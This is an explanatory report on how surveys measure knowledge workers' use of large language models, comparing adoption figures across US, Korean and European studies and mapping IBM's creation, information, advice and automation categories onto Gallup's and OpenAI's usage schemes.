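# How knowledge workers use large language models: what surveys report about creation, information-finding, advice and automation

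## Knowledge workers, language models and what surveys count as use

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then write, answer questions, summarise or produce computer code when instructed in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and since 2023 polling firms, universities, central banks and statistical offices have asked workers whether they use such tools at work, and for what.

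Researchers at IBM, Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues (2025), in *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work*, had employees of a large technology company describe their uses in their own words. They sorted the descriptions into four categories: creating things, finding or working with information, getting advice, and automating tasks. Any percentage for those categories depends on who counts as a user. Published figures for the share of US workers who use AI at work in 2026 include 45%, 52% and 55%, and all three can be right because surveys differ in whom they count.

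### The terms

Brachman and colleagues use the management scholar Thomas Davenport's definition of a knowledge worker: someone with a high degree of expertise, education or experience, whose job is mainly about "the creation, distribution, or application of knowledge". Accountants, lawyers, software developers and marketing managers all qualify. A delivery driver with expert knowledge of a city does not, because the job is mainly to move parcels. National surveys mostly sample the whole workforce and break the results down by industry or occupation, so anyone studying knowledge workers has to approximate the group, usually by looking at technology, finance, professional services and management.

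Generative AI is a broader term than LLM. It covers AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request, so a designer who makes a mock-up picture in Midjourney uses generative AI but not a language model. "AI" is broader still and includes spam filters and route planners. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps itself, using software tools. An agent asked to set up a meeting checks the calendars, picks a time and sends the invitation, whereas a chatbot only drafts it.

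There are two main ways to find out what people do with language models. A self-report survey asks people about their own use, so it relies on their estimates. A usage log is a product's own record of the messages people sent to it, so it is exact about use of that product but leaves out people who never used it.

The last term is the base, the group a percentage is taken of. If 50 of a firm's 100 employees use AI and 25 of those 50 write emails with it, then 50% of the firm's AI users write emails with AI, and 25% of all its employees do. Press coverage regularly reports one figure as the other.

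### Two American questions

The polling firm Gallup runs the best-known series, a quarterly web survey of employees. Its samples are very large. Between 4 and 19 February 2026, for example, it surveyed 23,717 people. Respondents are adults who work full time or part time for an organisation, and they belong to the Gallup Panel, which the firm recruits by random sampling. Gallup weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

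Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines "total" users as respondents who report using AI in their role a few times a year or more, and "frequent" users as those who report using it a few times a week or more. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees were total users, 30% were frequent users and 15% used AI daily. By August these figures had risen to 53%, 32% and 16%.

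The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), run by economists, reaches about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter through the commercial survey company Qualtrics. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Qualtrics panel has about 15 million members and is not a random sample of the country. Its members sign up and earn roughly two dollars for each completed questionnaire. To compensate for the lack of random sampling, the economists set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, and weight the results to match the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of employment. They also check the results on characteristics they did not target, such as earnings and tenure, and find a close match.

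Before answering the AI questions, respondents read that generative AI "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts", with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Those with a job then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% said yes.

At about the same time, Gallup reported 52% and the RPS reported 45%. Sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, because people who volunteer for online panels are, if anything, probably more at ease with new technology than average, which would raise the RPS figure. Wording seems a better explanation. Gallup asks about AI in general and counts someone who uses it three times a year. The RPS question covers only generative AI and is in the present tense, so a person who opened ChatGPT twice last winter may well answer "no". If so, an RPS "yes" falls somewhere between Gallup's occasional user and its frequent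 one.

### What moves the figure

Estimates of use depend heavily on how frequently someone must use a tool to count as a user. The clearest demonstration comes from South Korea, where Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 online in May and June 2025. They over-sampled small occupations to include enough machine operators as well as office clerks, then weighted the results to match the national workforce. Of these workers, 63.5% had ever used generative AI for any purpose, 51.8% had ever used it for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the previous week.

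The Korean figure of 51.8% counts anyone who has ever tried generative AI on a work task, so comparing it with the RPS figure of 45% doesn't reliably show how far Korea is ahead of the United States. The RPS also measures past-week use, which Dror Poleg, who publishes a tracker of the series, puts at nearly four in ten employed adults for the second quarter of 2026. By past-week use, Korea was still ahead, with a level in mid-2025 that the United States roughly matched a year later.

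US survey results also depend on how use is defined. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts as users only those who use AI for work at least once a month. By that definition, 45% of the 20,275 workers in its Northeastern University survey were users. The survey used an online sample that, like the RPS, relies on quotas and weights. Another 10% had tried AI once or twice, and counting them as users would raise the figure to 55%.

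Different thresholds do not fully explain why survey estimates of AI use differ. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study by Jobs for the Future, The Families & Workers Fund and Gallup, in which 28% of US employees said they used AI at least weekly and 54% said they had not used it at work. The 28% is lower than the 32% in Gallup's August tracking, even though "at least weekly" is a looser threshold than Gallup's own "a few times a week". Timing may explain part of the difference, since a two-year study can include older answers than the latest quarter of a fast-changing series. *AI at Work* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026), a survey with the polling firm Ipsos, puts weekly use at three in ten. It is reasonable to read these figures as about 30% weekly use and ignore differences of a couple of points.

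People also disagree about whether what they have done with an LLM counts as use. When Brachman and colleagues tested their questionnaire, participants who had played around with an LLM answered that they had not used one, because their experiments did not feel significant enough to mention. The researchers added an option for "just trying it". In the main survey, in summer 2023, 26.9% of the 216 participants had only tried LLMs, slightly more than the 24.5% who had used them for work. Those who had only tried LLMs could have answered a yes-or-no question either way.

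Vague frequency words cause a similar problem. In *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), staff at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States rated how often they used LLMs at work on a scale from "never" through "sometimes" to "always". A programmer and a grant officer may mean different things by "often". Gallup's "a few times a week" is more specific.

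What counts as use also depends on what the question calls the technology. If a question asks only about "AI", respondents can count software that has nothing to do with language models, though most seem to have chatbots in mind. Kemp (2025) reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that more than six in ten of the AI users Gallup surveyed named chatbots or virtual assistants among the tools they use.

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey interviewed about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in person across 35 countries, mostly in the first half of the year. Interviewers asked about "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT, Llama, DALL-E, Midjourney and Jasper as examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) finds that 12% reported using it, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Henseke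 notes that the wording covers more than generative AI, but the product names steer respondents strongly towards it.

Henseke compares this with a telephone survey of EU workers from 2024 and 2025, in which 30% had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in twelve months, two and a half times his own figure. The telephone survey was somewhat later, covered a whole year of use, and used a term that could include nearly anything with a smart feature. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 32.7% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 in 2025 had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 46.1% of those had used it for work. Multiplying the two gives a third estimate of about 15%, but this is a share of all people in that age range, including students and pensioners.

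Bick and colleagues named example products in their survey because some people know the name ChatGPT better than the phrase "generative AI". But the names also draw attention to chat windows and away from AI inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions, so they treat their 45% figure as a lower bound.

The answer format also affects how many people count as users. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau gave workers a list of 11 work tasks and asked which ones they had used AI for. According to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), about 55% had used it for at least one. Gallup's February figure was 50%. The list may be why the Census figure is higher, since people who would not describe themselves as AI users may still recognise a task such as "search for information". Gallup's own results also changed with the format. In May 2025 it asked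 employees whether their organisation had adopted AI, offering only yes or no, and 44% said yes. In August it added "don't know", which 23% chose, and the yes answers fell to 37%. The new option is a much more likely reason for the fall than companies abandoning AI.

Some widely quoted figures measure adoption by firms, not use by workers. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) reports that in November 2025, 78% of the US labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and about 54% at firms that used LLMs. Both figures come from a survey of senior leaders. Workers at these firms may not use AI themselves, so the 78% is compatible with the RPS figure of about 41% for the same month. The Census Bureau's figure, about 18% at the end of 2025 according to TechInformed, is a share of firms rather than workers, and most firms are small. The Census survey used to cover only AI used in producing goods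 and services, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes a jump in the reported rate to a broader question.

| Source | When | What counted as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US | August 2026 | AI in one's role, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup, US | August 2026 | AI in one's role, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues, US | May 2026 | "Yes" to using generative AI for one's job | 45% |
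| Route Fifty on the Census Bureau, US | March 2026 | AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks | 55% |
| Lazer and colleagues, US | June to August 2026 | AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| Chalfant on Jobs for the Future and Gallup, US | Published October 2026 | AI at least weekly | 28% |
| Suh and Oh, South Korea | May to June 2025 | Generative AI for work, ever | 51.8% |
| Suh and Oh, South Korea | May to June 2025 | Generative AI for work, last week | 37.4% |
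| Henseke, 35 European countries | Mostly early 2024 | "Yes" to AI that simplifies mental tasks or makes recommendations | 12% |

### Growth since 2023

In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed the surveys available in February 2025 and found that estimates of worker adoption ranged from 20% to 40%. They attributed part of the spread to differences in measurement, and noted that every series with more than one data point was rising fast.

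Surveys that repeat the same question avoid most of the problems above, and Gallup's series is the longest. When Gallup first asked in 2023, 21% of employees used AI at least occasionally (Fortune, 2026), and 11% used it a few times a week or more (eWeek, *Daily AI Use at Work Has Doubled*, 2025). The quarterly figures since mid-2025 are below, with those for early 2026 taken from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026).

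| Gallup survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The first column is flattening, but the other two are not. The share of users who use AI daily rose from one in five in mid-2025 to three in ten by August 2026, so recent growth comes more from heavier use than from people trying AI for the first time. The RPS figure has also risen, from 26% of workers in late 2024 to 45% in May 2026, but Bick and colleagues find that the average work user's weekly hours with generative AI have stayed flat. The two results are compatible if people use the tools on more days but for less time each day, or if new users who use them lightly hold the average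 down. We can't tell from either survey which explanation is right.

### Where use concentrates

National averages greatly understate AI use among knowledge workers. In the third quarter of 2025, 76% of employees in technology, 58% in finance and 57% in professional services told Gallup they used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 33% in retail and 38% in manufacturing. Daily use a year later was even more uneven, at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% everywhere else.

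The RPS, which asks a narrower question, shows the same pattern. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a set of series in the St. Louis Fed's public database, 71.9% of people in management occupations used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 49.6% a year earlier. In professional, scientific and technical services the share was 69.5%. The typical manager or consultant now uses generative AI at work, so the more interesting question is what they use it for.

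Frequent use varies as much by seniority as by industry. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) reports that 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) were frequent users in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17%, 15% and 9% in 2023. Gallup describes a widening gap between leaders and individual contributors, which grew from 8 to 25 percentage points. The ratio hardly changed, with leaders about twice as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in both years.

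### Converting from one base to another

Most published lists of what people do with AI take AI users as their base, because pollsters put the question only to them. Kemp reports that 51% of AI users write or edit with AI. To turn that into a share of all employees, multiply it by the share of employees who use AI, which in the same survey was 52%:

0.51 × 0.52 = 0.265, or about 27% of employees.

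The choice of base matters when comparing surveys. In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, 32% of all workers had used AI to write communications, documentation or instructions. Gallup's figure for AI writing is 51%, but it covers a narrower group. As a share of all workers, it is 27%, five points below the Census figure.

The multiplication works only within a single survey. Gallup's 51% describes people who use any AI at least a few times a year, so applying it to the 45% who answered yes in the RPS would assume that both groups use AI in the same way. The multiplication also doesn't work for a single industry, because 51% is an average over all users, and software developers and shop managers may write with AI at different rates.

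## Four kinds of use: creation, information, advice and automation

Brachman and colleagues drew their four categories from the answers to their summer 2023 survey. In autumn 2024 they recruited a new group of employees at the same company, who ticked their uses on a list made from those categories. Both samples are small and consist of volunteers, so we can't learn much about knowledge workers in general from the percentages. The categories are more useful, because we can use them to compare surveys that divide up AI use in different ways.

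### The 2023 survey

The researchers recruited participants through posts in more than 80 internal Slack channels between 23 June and 1 August 2023. They asked only about LLMs that take in and produce text, such as ChatGPT. They used open questions because the tools were still new and they wanted to hear how employees described their own use.

Of the 380 employees who started the survey, 45 quit during the background questions and 119 during the detailed questions about LLM use, which left 216. If people with little to say about LLMs were more likely to quit, the results overstate how much the company's employees used them.

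The researchers grouped participants by the most serious use each person reported. Of these participants, 53 had used an LLM for work, 60 had used one for a personal task but not for work, 58 had only tried one out, and 45 had done none of these. Anyone who ticked work use answered questions about work, even if they had also ticked other uses.

Only the 53 work users can tell us how people use LLMs at work, but all 171 people who had at least tried an LLM described what they did with it. The three groups did noticeably different things:

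- Work users asked for code, database commands, draft replies for a customer chatbot and help starting a job advertisement.
- Personal users asked for travel itineraries and recipes, and some wanted advice on a respiratory infection or on buying a house.
- People who had only tried an LLM asked for children's stories and wedding speeches, or put questions to it that they could already answer, to see whether it got them right.

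Searching for information was especially common among people who were only trying LLMs out, and asking a chatbot a question to test it looks the same as searching. An average over all 171 respondents would therefore make information-finding look more important at work than it was.

### From descriptions to categories

The researchers used thematic analysis, a standard method for finding patterns in written answers. Two of them read all the descriptions several times. They then gave the descriptions short labels and grouped similar labels into themes. They checked that the descriptions fitted the themes, revised the themes where necessary, and defined and named each one. For example, they grouped a participant who had an LLM write tests for a program with participants who wanted an Excel script or a job advertisement, because in each case the LLM made something new for the worker to use.

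The researchers worked inductively, drawing the categories from the answers instead of starting with a list. They did not measure how often two people sorting the answers separately would agree, so we don't know how often another team would have sorted them differently. Leaving this out is normal in the "reflexive" version of the method, which treats the analysts' judgement as part of the analysis. Researchers who use AI models to sort conversations usually do measure agreement. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, compared a model's labels for the subject of 100 conversations with human labels and found an agreement score of 0.715, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

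The IBM analysis divided the four categories into ten sub-categories. The examples below come from *How Knowledge Workers Use and Want to Use LLMs in an Enterprise Context* (Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter report on the 2023 survey.

| Category | Sub-category | What the worker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Artifact | Something new, to use as it is or after changes | Write a snippet of Python code |
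| Creation | Idea | An idea to use indirectly | Suggest personas (invented typical customers) for a design project |
| Information | Search | A fact or piece of information | Find a better description of some open-source code |
| Information | Learn | A broader understanding of a new topic | Explain how different technologies work |
| Information | Summarise | A shorter version with the important points | Summarise text from external websites |
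| Information | Analyse | A new insight from information or data | Analyse logs, the records software keeps of its activity |
| Advice | Improve | A better version of something | Rewrite text that is too complex |
| Advice | Guidance | Help in making a decision | Work out how long a project should take |
| Advice | Validation | A check against rules or requirements | Check that a document includes every required element |
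| Automation | Automation | A task done in a piece of software with little or no human effort | Schedule a meeting for several people and move the meetings it clashes with |

Some of these categories are hard to tell apart. Workers use an artifact directly, unlike an idea, but many participants treated artifacts as drafts. One said that the code an LLM wrote didn't work but was a helpful starting point. A draft that the worker completely rewrites has served as an idea.

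Automation describes how little the worker has to do, whereas the other nine sub-categories describe what the worker gets from the LLM, such as a fact, a draft or a check. Any of the other nine can therefore also be automated. For example, a system that answers routine emails without supervision both creates text and automates a task.

Some evidence suggests that the list is nearly complete. Brachman and colleagues note that an interview study of 22 information workers in spring 2023 had already found six of the ten uses. In their own 2024 survey, only three participants chose "other" and wrote in a use. Their answers were "testing ideas", "social selling" and "consolidating information", and at least two of these fit existing sub-categories fairly well. People who are given a list tend to choose from it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but the list doesn't seem to have an obvious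 gap.

### What the workers reported

In 2023, creating artifacts was the most common use in all three groups. Searching was the most common information use, and improving existing text or code was the most common kind of advice. Few people described analysing data. Nobody described automation, probably because participants did not yet have LLM tools built into their email, calendars and spreadsheets.

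About 60% of work users' tasks belonged to a larger workflow, but only 11% of work users had used an LLM for more than one part of it. Before using an LLM for the task, 68% of work users had done it themselves by hand, 17% had used another tool, 8% had had help from other people and 8% had not done it at all.

The 2024 survey ran from 11 September to 17 October and had 107 participants, of whom 37 had used LLMs for work, 32 only for personal tasks, and 29 only to try them out. This time information uses were the most common, and searching, learning and summarising were all very common. Creating artifacts and ideas was still common. Advice was again less common, and its most frequent form was improvement.

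Several participants now ticked automation. The researchers asked each participant to describe one use, chosen at random from those they had ticked, and none of the descriptions covered automation, so we don't know what these people meant by it. An employee who has an LLM write a script that files a report every Friday might well tick automation, though the researchers' definitions would class this as creation because the LLM produced an artifact.

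In 2023, 181 of the 216 participants also described what they would like to use LLMs for in an ideal future, most often creating artifacts. In 2024, automation was the most wanted use, ticked by nearly 70% of participants, followed by validation and analysis. Their examples of tasks to automate included expense reports, time reports and booking leave. Participants could tick automation without committing to it, so the 70% reflects its appeal and doesn't predict how many will hand such tasks over.

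### Why the 2023 and 2024 counts cannot be compared

The apparent shift from creating things to finding information between the 2023 and 2024 surveys could come entirely from the change in question format. Brachman and colleagues warn against comparing the frequencies, because in 2023 they did not ask participants to describe every task. The 2023 survey recorded the uses that came to mind, while the 2024 survey recorded the uses people recognised on a list. A worker who is asked for an example is likely to mention the program an LLM wrote and forget the dozen small questions, but will tick "search" when it is offered as an option.

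The participants differed too. On a ten-point scale of programming experience, people who used the models for work averaged 6.1 in 2023 and 4.3 in 2024. People who program less probably ask for less code, and code was one of the main artifacts in 2023. The company had also run a large education campaign on generative AI between the surveys.

A third explanation, which the researchers favour for some of the results, is that the technology improved. By late 2024 LLMs could take in much longer texts, which made summarising more practical, and some tools could search the web and cite their sources. Workers may therefore really have used LLMs more for information, but the two surveys can't separate this cause from the others.

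The share of participants who used LLMs for work is easier to compare, because the researchers asked about it in much the same way both times. It rose from 24.5% of 216 participants to 34.6% of 107, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if we treat both groups as random samples. The national surveys are much better evidence that use was growing.

### Who took part

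Every participant in both surveys said their work was at least somewhat related to AI. The company makes LLMs, and 45% of the 2023 participants and 48% of the 2024 participants had a technical role. In 2023 the rest worked mainly in fields such as design, sales and marketing. Only three participants worked in finance, two in law and two in accounting, so the categories are based on very few people in professions usually seen as typical knowledge work.

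The technical roles probably increased code's share of what people created. The company's rules may have reduced other uses. The company restricted some LLMs for work because of privacy concerns, and people using LLMs for work typically summarised public web pages. At a firm that lets employees paste confidential documents into an approved tool, summarisation and analysis might have been common in 2023 as well.

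### Gallup's list

Kemp reports how many AI users chose each use in Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026. The third column below converts each figure into a share of all employees, and the last column gives the nearest IBM category.

| Use in Gallup's survey | Share of AI users | Share of all employees | Nearest IBM category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 51% | 27% | Creation (artifact) and advice (improve) |
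| Search or research | 49% | 25% | Information (search, learn) |
| General assistance or problem-solving | 39% | 20% | Mostly advice (guidance) |
| Data science or analytics | 18% | 9% | Information (analyse) |
| Presentations or slide decks | 17% | 9% | Creation (artifact) |
| Coding assistance | 16% | 8% | Creation (artifact) and advice |
| Automation or process automation | 16% | 8% | Automation |

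Gallup's list also had items for managing email or communication, managing knowledge or information, and managing tasks, schedules or projects. Respondents could choose several. The seven shares in the table add up to 206%, so AI users chose at least two items on average.

These figures can't be converted into shares for IBM's four categories, because "writing and editing" combines drafting a new text, which the IBM researchers call creation, with improving an existing one, which they call advice. If everyone who chose that item only edited, and everyone who chose coding only wanted help with existing code, the share for creation could be as low as the 17% who make presentations. If everyone who chose "writing and editing" drafted new text, it would be at least 51%. The share for information is at least the 49% who search or research. Writing comes first on Gallup's list, but we can't tell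 from the list whether more people use AI to create things than to find information.

The overall figures also depend on the share of AI users who are frequent users, which was more than half in that quarter. Among frequent users, 22% use AI for coding and 21% for automation, compared with 8% of less frequent users for each. If the share of frequent users keeps growing, Gallup's figure for automation will rise even if neither group changes its habits.

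### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI classifies messages, whereas Gallup and IBM classify what people report. The scheme comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. They sort every message into one of three groups:

- **Asking** means seeking information or advice in order to "be better informed or make better decisions". One example is "How do I create a budget for this quarter?"
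- **Doing** means having ChatGPT perform a task, usually one whose output the model mainly produces. Examples are drafting a report and turning the names and dates in a text into a table.
- **Expressing** covers messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, such as a remark about how the user feels.

An AI model classifies the messages, following instructions that OpenAI publishes. It labels the user's latest message with exactly one of the three words, using the earlier messages as context. It follows separate instructions to classify whether the message relates to work and which topic it belongs to, such as writing or technical help. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still uses this scheme for messages up to September 2026, but it covers only accounts that individuals manage, which excludes ChatGPT's company accounts.

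Asking and doing each span several of IBM's categories. Asking includes searching, learning and guidance, so it covers parts of both information and advice. Doing includes creating and improving artifacts, summarising, analysing and most automation. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that doing dominates at work, and gives editing, coding and analysis as examples of doing. Validation is harder to place, but Ma and colleagues, who use the same scheme, count a request for an evaluation as asking.

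Surveys and OpenAI's data also differ in what they count, which is workers in surveys and messages in OpenAI's data. A worker who drafts one email and asks fifty questions counts once for writing and once for searching in a survey, but adds one message to "doing" and fifty to "asking" in OpenAI's data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which covers ChatGPT's version for companies, gives both counts and finds that messages are concentrated in fewer tasks than users are.

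### The same request in three schemes

The table shows which categories some typical requests fall under. Gallup's respondents classify their own use, so the Gallup column gives the items a worker would most likely choose. The OpenAI column adds the topic in brackets.

| Request | IBM | Gallup | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft an email to this supplier" | Creation (artifact) | Writing and editing, perhaps email management | Doing (writing) |
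| "Polish this email" | Advice (improve) | Writing and editing, perhaps email management | Doing (writing) |
| "Summarise this report for my client" | Information (summarise) or creation (artifact) | Writing and editing, or search or research | Doing (writing) |
| "Why does this code fail?" | Advice (guidance or validation) | Coding assistance, or problem-solving | Asking (technical help) |
| "Fix this code" | Advice (improve) | Coding assistance | Doing (technical help) |
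| "When did this rule take effect?" | Information (search) | Search or research | Asking (seeking information) |
| "Suggest ten titles for my talk" | Creation (idea) | Writing and editing, or general assistance | Doing (practical guidance) |
| "Research this market and write a briefing", to an agent | Information, creation and automation | Search or research, writing and editing, automation | Doing (depends on the message) |

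Polishing an email is probably the most important case because it's so common. The IBM researchers call it advice because the worker already has a text and the LLM acts rather like a colleague who reads it over. One objection is that the worker gets back a finished text, not a recommendation to consider. One participant asked an LLM only to fix the grammar and got back a paragraph with a different meaning, which is closer to new writing than to advice. There is also no clear line between improving a text and creating one. When a worker uses an LLM to turn three rough notes into an email, the worker supplies the content but the LLM writes nearly all the sentences. OpenAI avoids the problem by counting both as "doing", so its intent labels can't be used to distinguish workers who write a draft and then edit it with AI from those who no longer write first drafts.

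The purpose of a request can matter more than its wording. A worker might want a summary of a report to learn what is in it without reading it all, and then the summary is information. If the worker sends it to a client, it is a product, and someone has to check it as carefully as anything else that leaves the firm. An IBM participant could tick both uses. OpenAI's classifier usually has only the text of the conversation, and its topic labels don't quite fit either use. One label covers summaries of topics the user has not "provided in detail", so a summary of an uploaded report fits better under the label for modifying the user's own text. Both labels belong to the writing group, so the choice doesn't affect the broader totals.

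Requests for help with failing code can be classified differently depending on a few words. "Why does this fail?" counts as asking and "fix this" counts as doing, though the worker has the same problem and may be equally happy with either answer. IBM's researchers put both under advice. Gallup respondents can choose coding assistance, but "general assistance or problem-solving" fits just as well, and a worker who chooses only the general item is not counted in the coding figure.

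Jobs with several steps are the hardest to classify. Suppose a worker asks ChatGPT three questions about a competitor and then has it write a two-page briefing. In a survey, the worker can tick both searching and writing. OpenAI counts three messages as asking and one as doing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same main title and labels as the OpenAI paper, studies conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It gives each conversation the label that most of its messages have, so this one would count as asking, although it ended in a briefing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), on Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, labels one message chosen at random from each conversation, so the label would have a three in four chance of coming from a question.

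If the worker instead gives the whole job to an agent in a single message, OpenAI's instructions would classify that message as doing. The three questions would no longer be counted, because the agent looks up the answers itself. As people hand more such jobs to agents, the share of messages classified as asking can fall even though workers rely on AI for just as much information as before.

One solution is to let a request carry several labels, as the AI Observatory taxonomy does. It has separate categories for generating content, editing and formatting, analysing information, and advice, so a polished email doesn't have to count as either creation or advice. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applies the taxonomy to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The shares of the taxonomy's nine functions add up to about 227%, or more than two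 labels per item on average. These shares can't be read as parts of total use, but they record both the research and the writing when a worker wants both.

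## Creation: drafting and editing text, writing code and finding ideas

In the IBM scheme, creation covers both ideas and artifacts such as emails and programs. Brachman and colleagues count improving an existing text as advice, but most surveys offer writing and editing as a single answer, so this section covers them together.

### First drafts

Participants in the IBM surveys had already used LLMs to work on the chatbot replies and the job advertisement, and they wanted future help with reports, sales presentations and performance reviews. One hoped to hand over the "fluffy part of documents". *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of studies of professionals who use generative AI, adds product descriptions, merchandise and game assets to these uses.

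The participant with the chatbot replies called them "'starter' draft responses", then adapted them to the company's style and corrected the facts. The participant with the job advertisement said the LLM removed something "akin to writers block", which would be useful even if the final advertisement used none of the LLM's wording. Code that didn't run as given could also be a useful start.

LLMs have improved a great deal since 2023, so workers may now correct less, but they still seem to do a good deal of adapting and checking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers in a wide range of professions. Generative AI made it easier to produce content, but workers then spent time adapting it to their needs and standards. The researchers first showed participants examples of critical thinking,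 such as checking the tone of a generated email, so the answers may overstate how much people check in an ordinary week.

### Flat style and changed meaning

IBM participants had two main complaints about text. The first was that LLMs made everything too tidy, "like a boring human trying to sound 'correct'", as one participant who did creative work put it. The second was that fixing the grammar of a paragraph could change its meaning.

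An experiment suggests that the grammar complaint describes a common problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave three LLMs the original essays and the same comments, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then measured how far each revision had moved from the original, using software that represents each text as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together.

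The students' own revisions shifted their essays a little, in many different directions. LLM edits shifted them further and nearly all in the same direction, and the shift was still substantial when the LLMs were told to fix only the grammar. For example, one student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but it kept the conclusion that America is not ready and removed "perhaps".

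The three LLMs were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, their makers' smaller and cheaper models. A stronger model might follow a narrow instruction better. Opinion essays also leave more room for reinterpretation than a message about a delivery date. Even so, a worker who has an LLM proofread a contract summary or a performance review should check that its meaning hasn't changed, which uses up some of the time saved.

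### Emails, reports and minutes in the public sector

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on office jobs outside the technology industry. It reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers, conducted in March 2025 and published 20 months later, in November 2026. About 1,000 participants lived in the United Kingdom, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 in seven EU countries.

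The participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Participants in every country answered a seven-minute questionnaire in English. A third worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, and 64% were under 40. The researchers did not weight the answers, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent each country's public workforce and may lean towards people comfortable with technology.

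Of these participants, 68% had used generative AI at work, and only they saw the list of tasks. More than 70% of them used it to write emails. More than half used it for "reading, reviewing and editing" documents or paperwork, and more than half for writing or reviewing reports. As a share of everyone surveyed, the email figure is about:

0.70 × 0.68 = 0.48, or roughly half.

That is much higher than the 27% of US employees who, according to Gallup, wrote or edited with AI a year later. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. The public sector participants were young, and the South Africans, a quarter of the sample, used generative AI far more than the others. The surveys also list different uses. Gallup has a separate item for managing email, so some people who write emails with AI may tick that instead of "writing and editing".

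The share of participants who had used generative AI varied widely by profession, but the tasks they used it for varied much less. In technology and digital services, 88% had used it, as had 79% in education, compared with 53% in public safety and 49% in social welfare and housing. In every profession, administrative writing and paperwork ranked high among the uses, and working directly with the public ranked lowest. Processing and analysing data was most common in technology, finance, environmental work and healthcare.

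Social welfare and housing had the lowest overall use of language models, but users there reported using them a lot for meeting minutes. Minutes, like a summary written for a client, are both information and a new document that colleagues may rely on months later.

Public servants might use AI for a report about a citizen but not for a conversation with one, probably because they can correct a draft before anybody else sees it. Privacy is another likely reason, since more than 70% of all participants were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems. Esnaashari and colleagues did not ask about the reasons for each task, so both explanations are guesses.

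Of the three items, only the email one is clearly about writing. A housing officer who has ChatGPT explain a long form, without editing anything, could reasonably tick "reading, reviewing and editing". The figures therefore show that public servants use generative AI mainly for documents, but not how many produce documents with it and how many mostly read with it.

### Ideas

Ideas from an LLM may not be visible in the finished product. Besides personas, IBM participants asked LLMs for titles, keywords and a list of design and research skills that a team might want to develop. Professionals in *Generative AI & Changing Work* added generative AI to brainstorming methods they already used, such as reverse thinking, and software developers used it to explore new ways to solve a problem.

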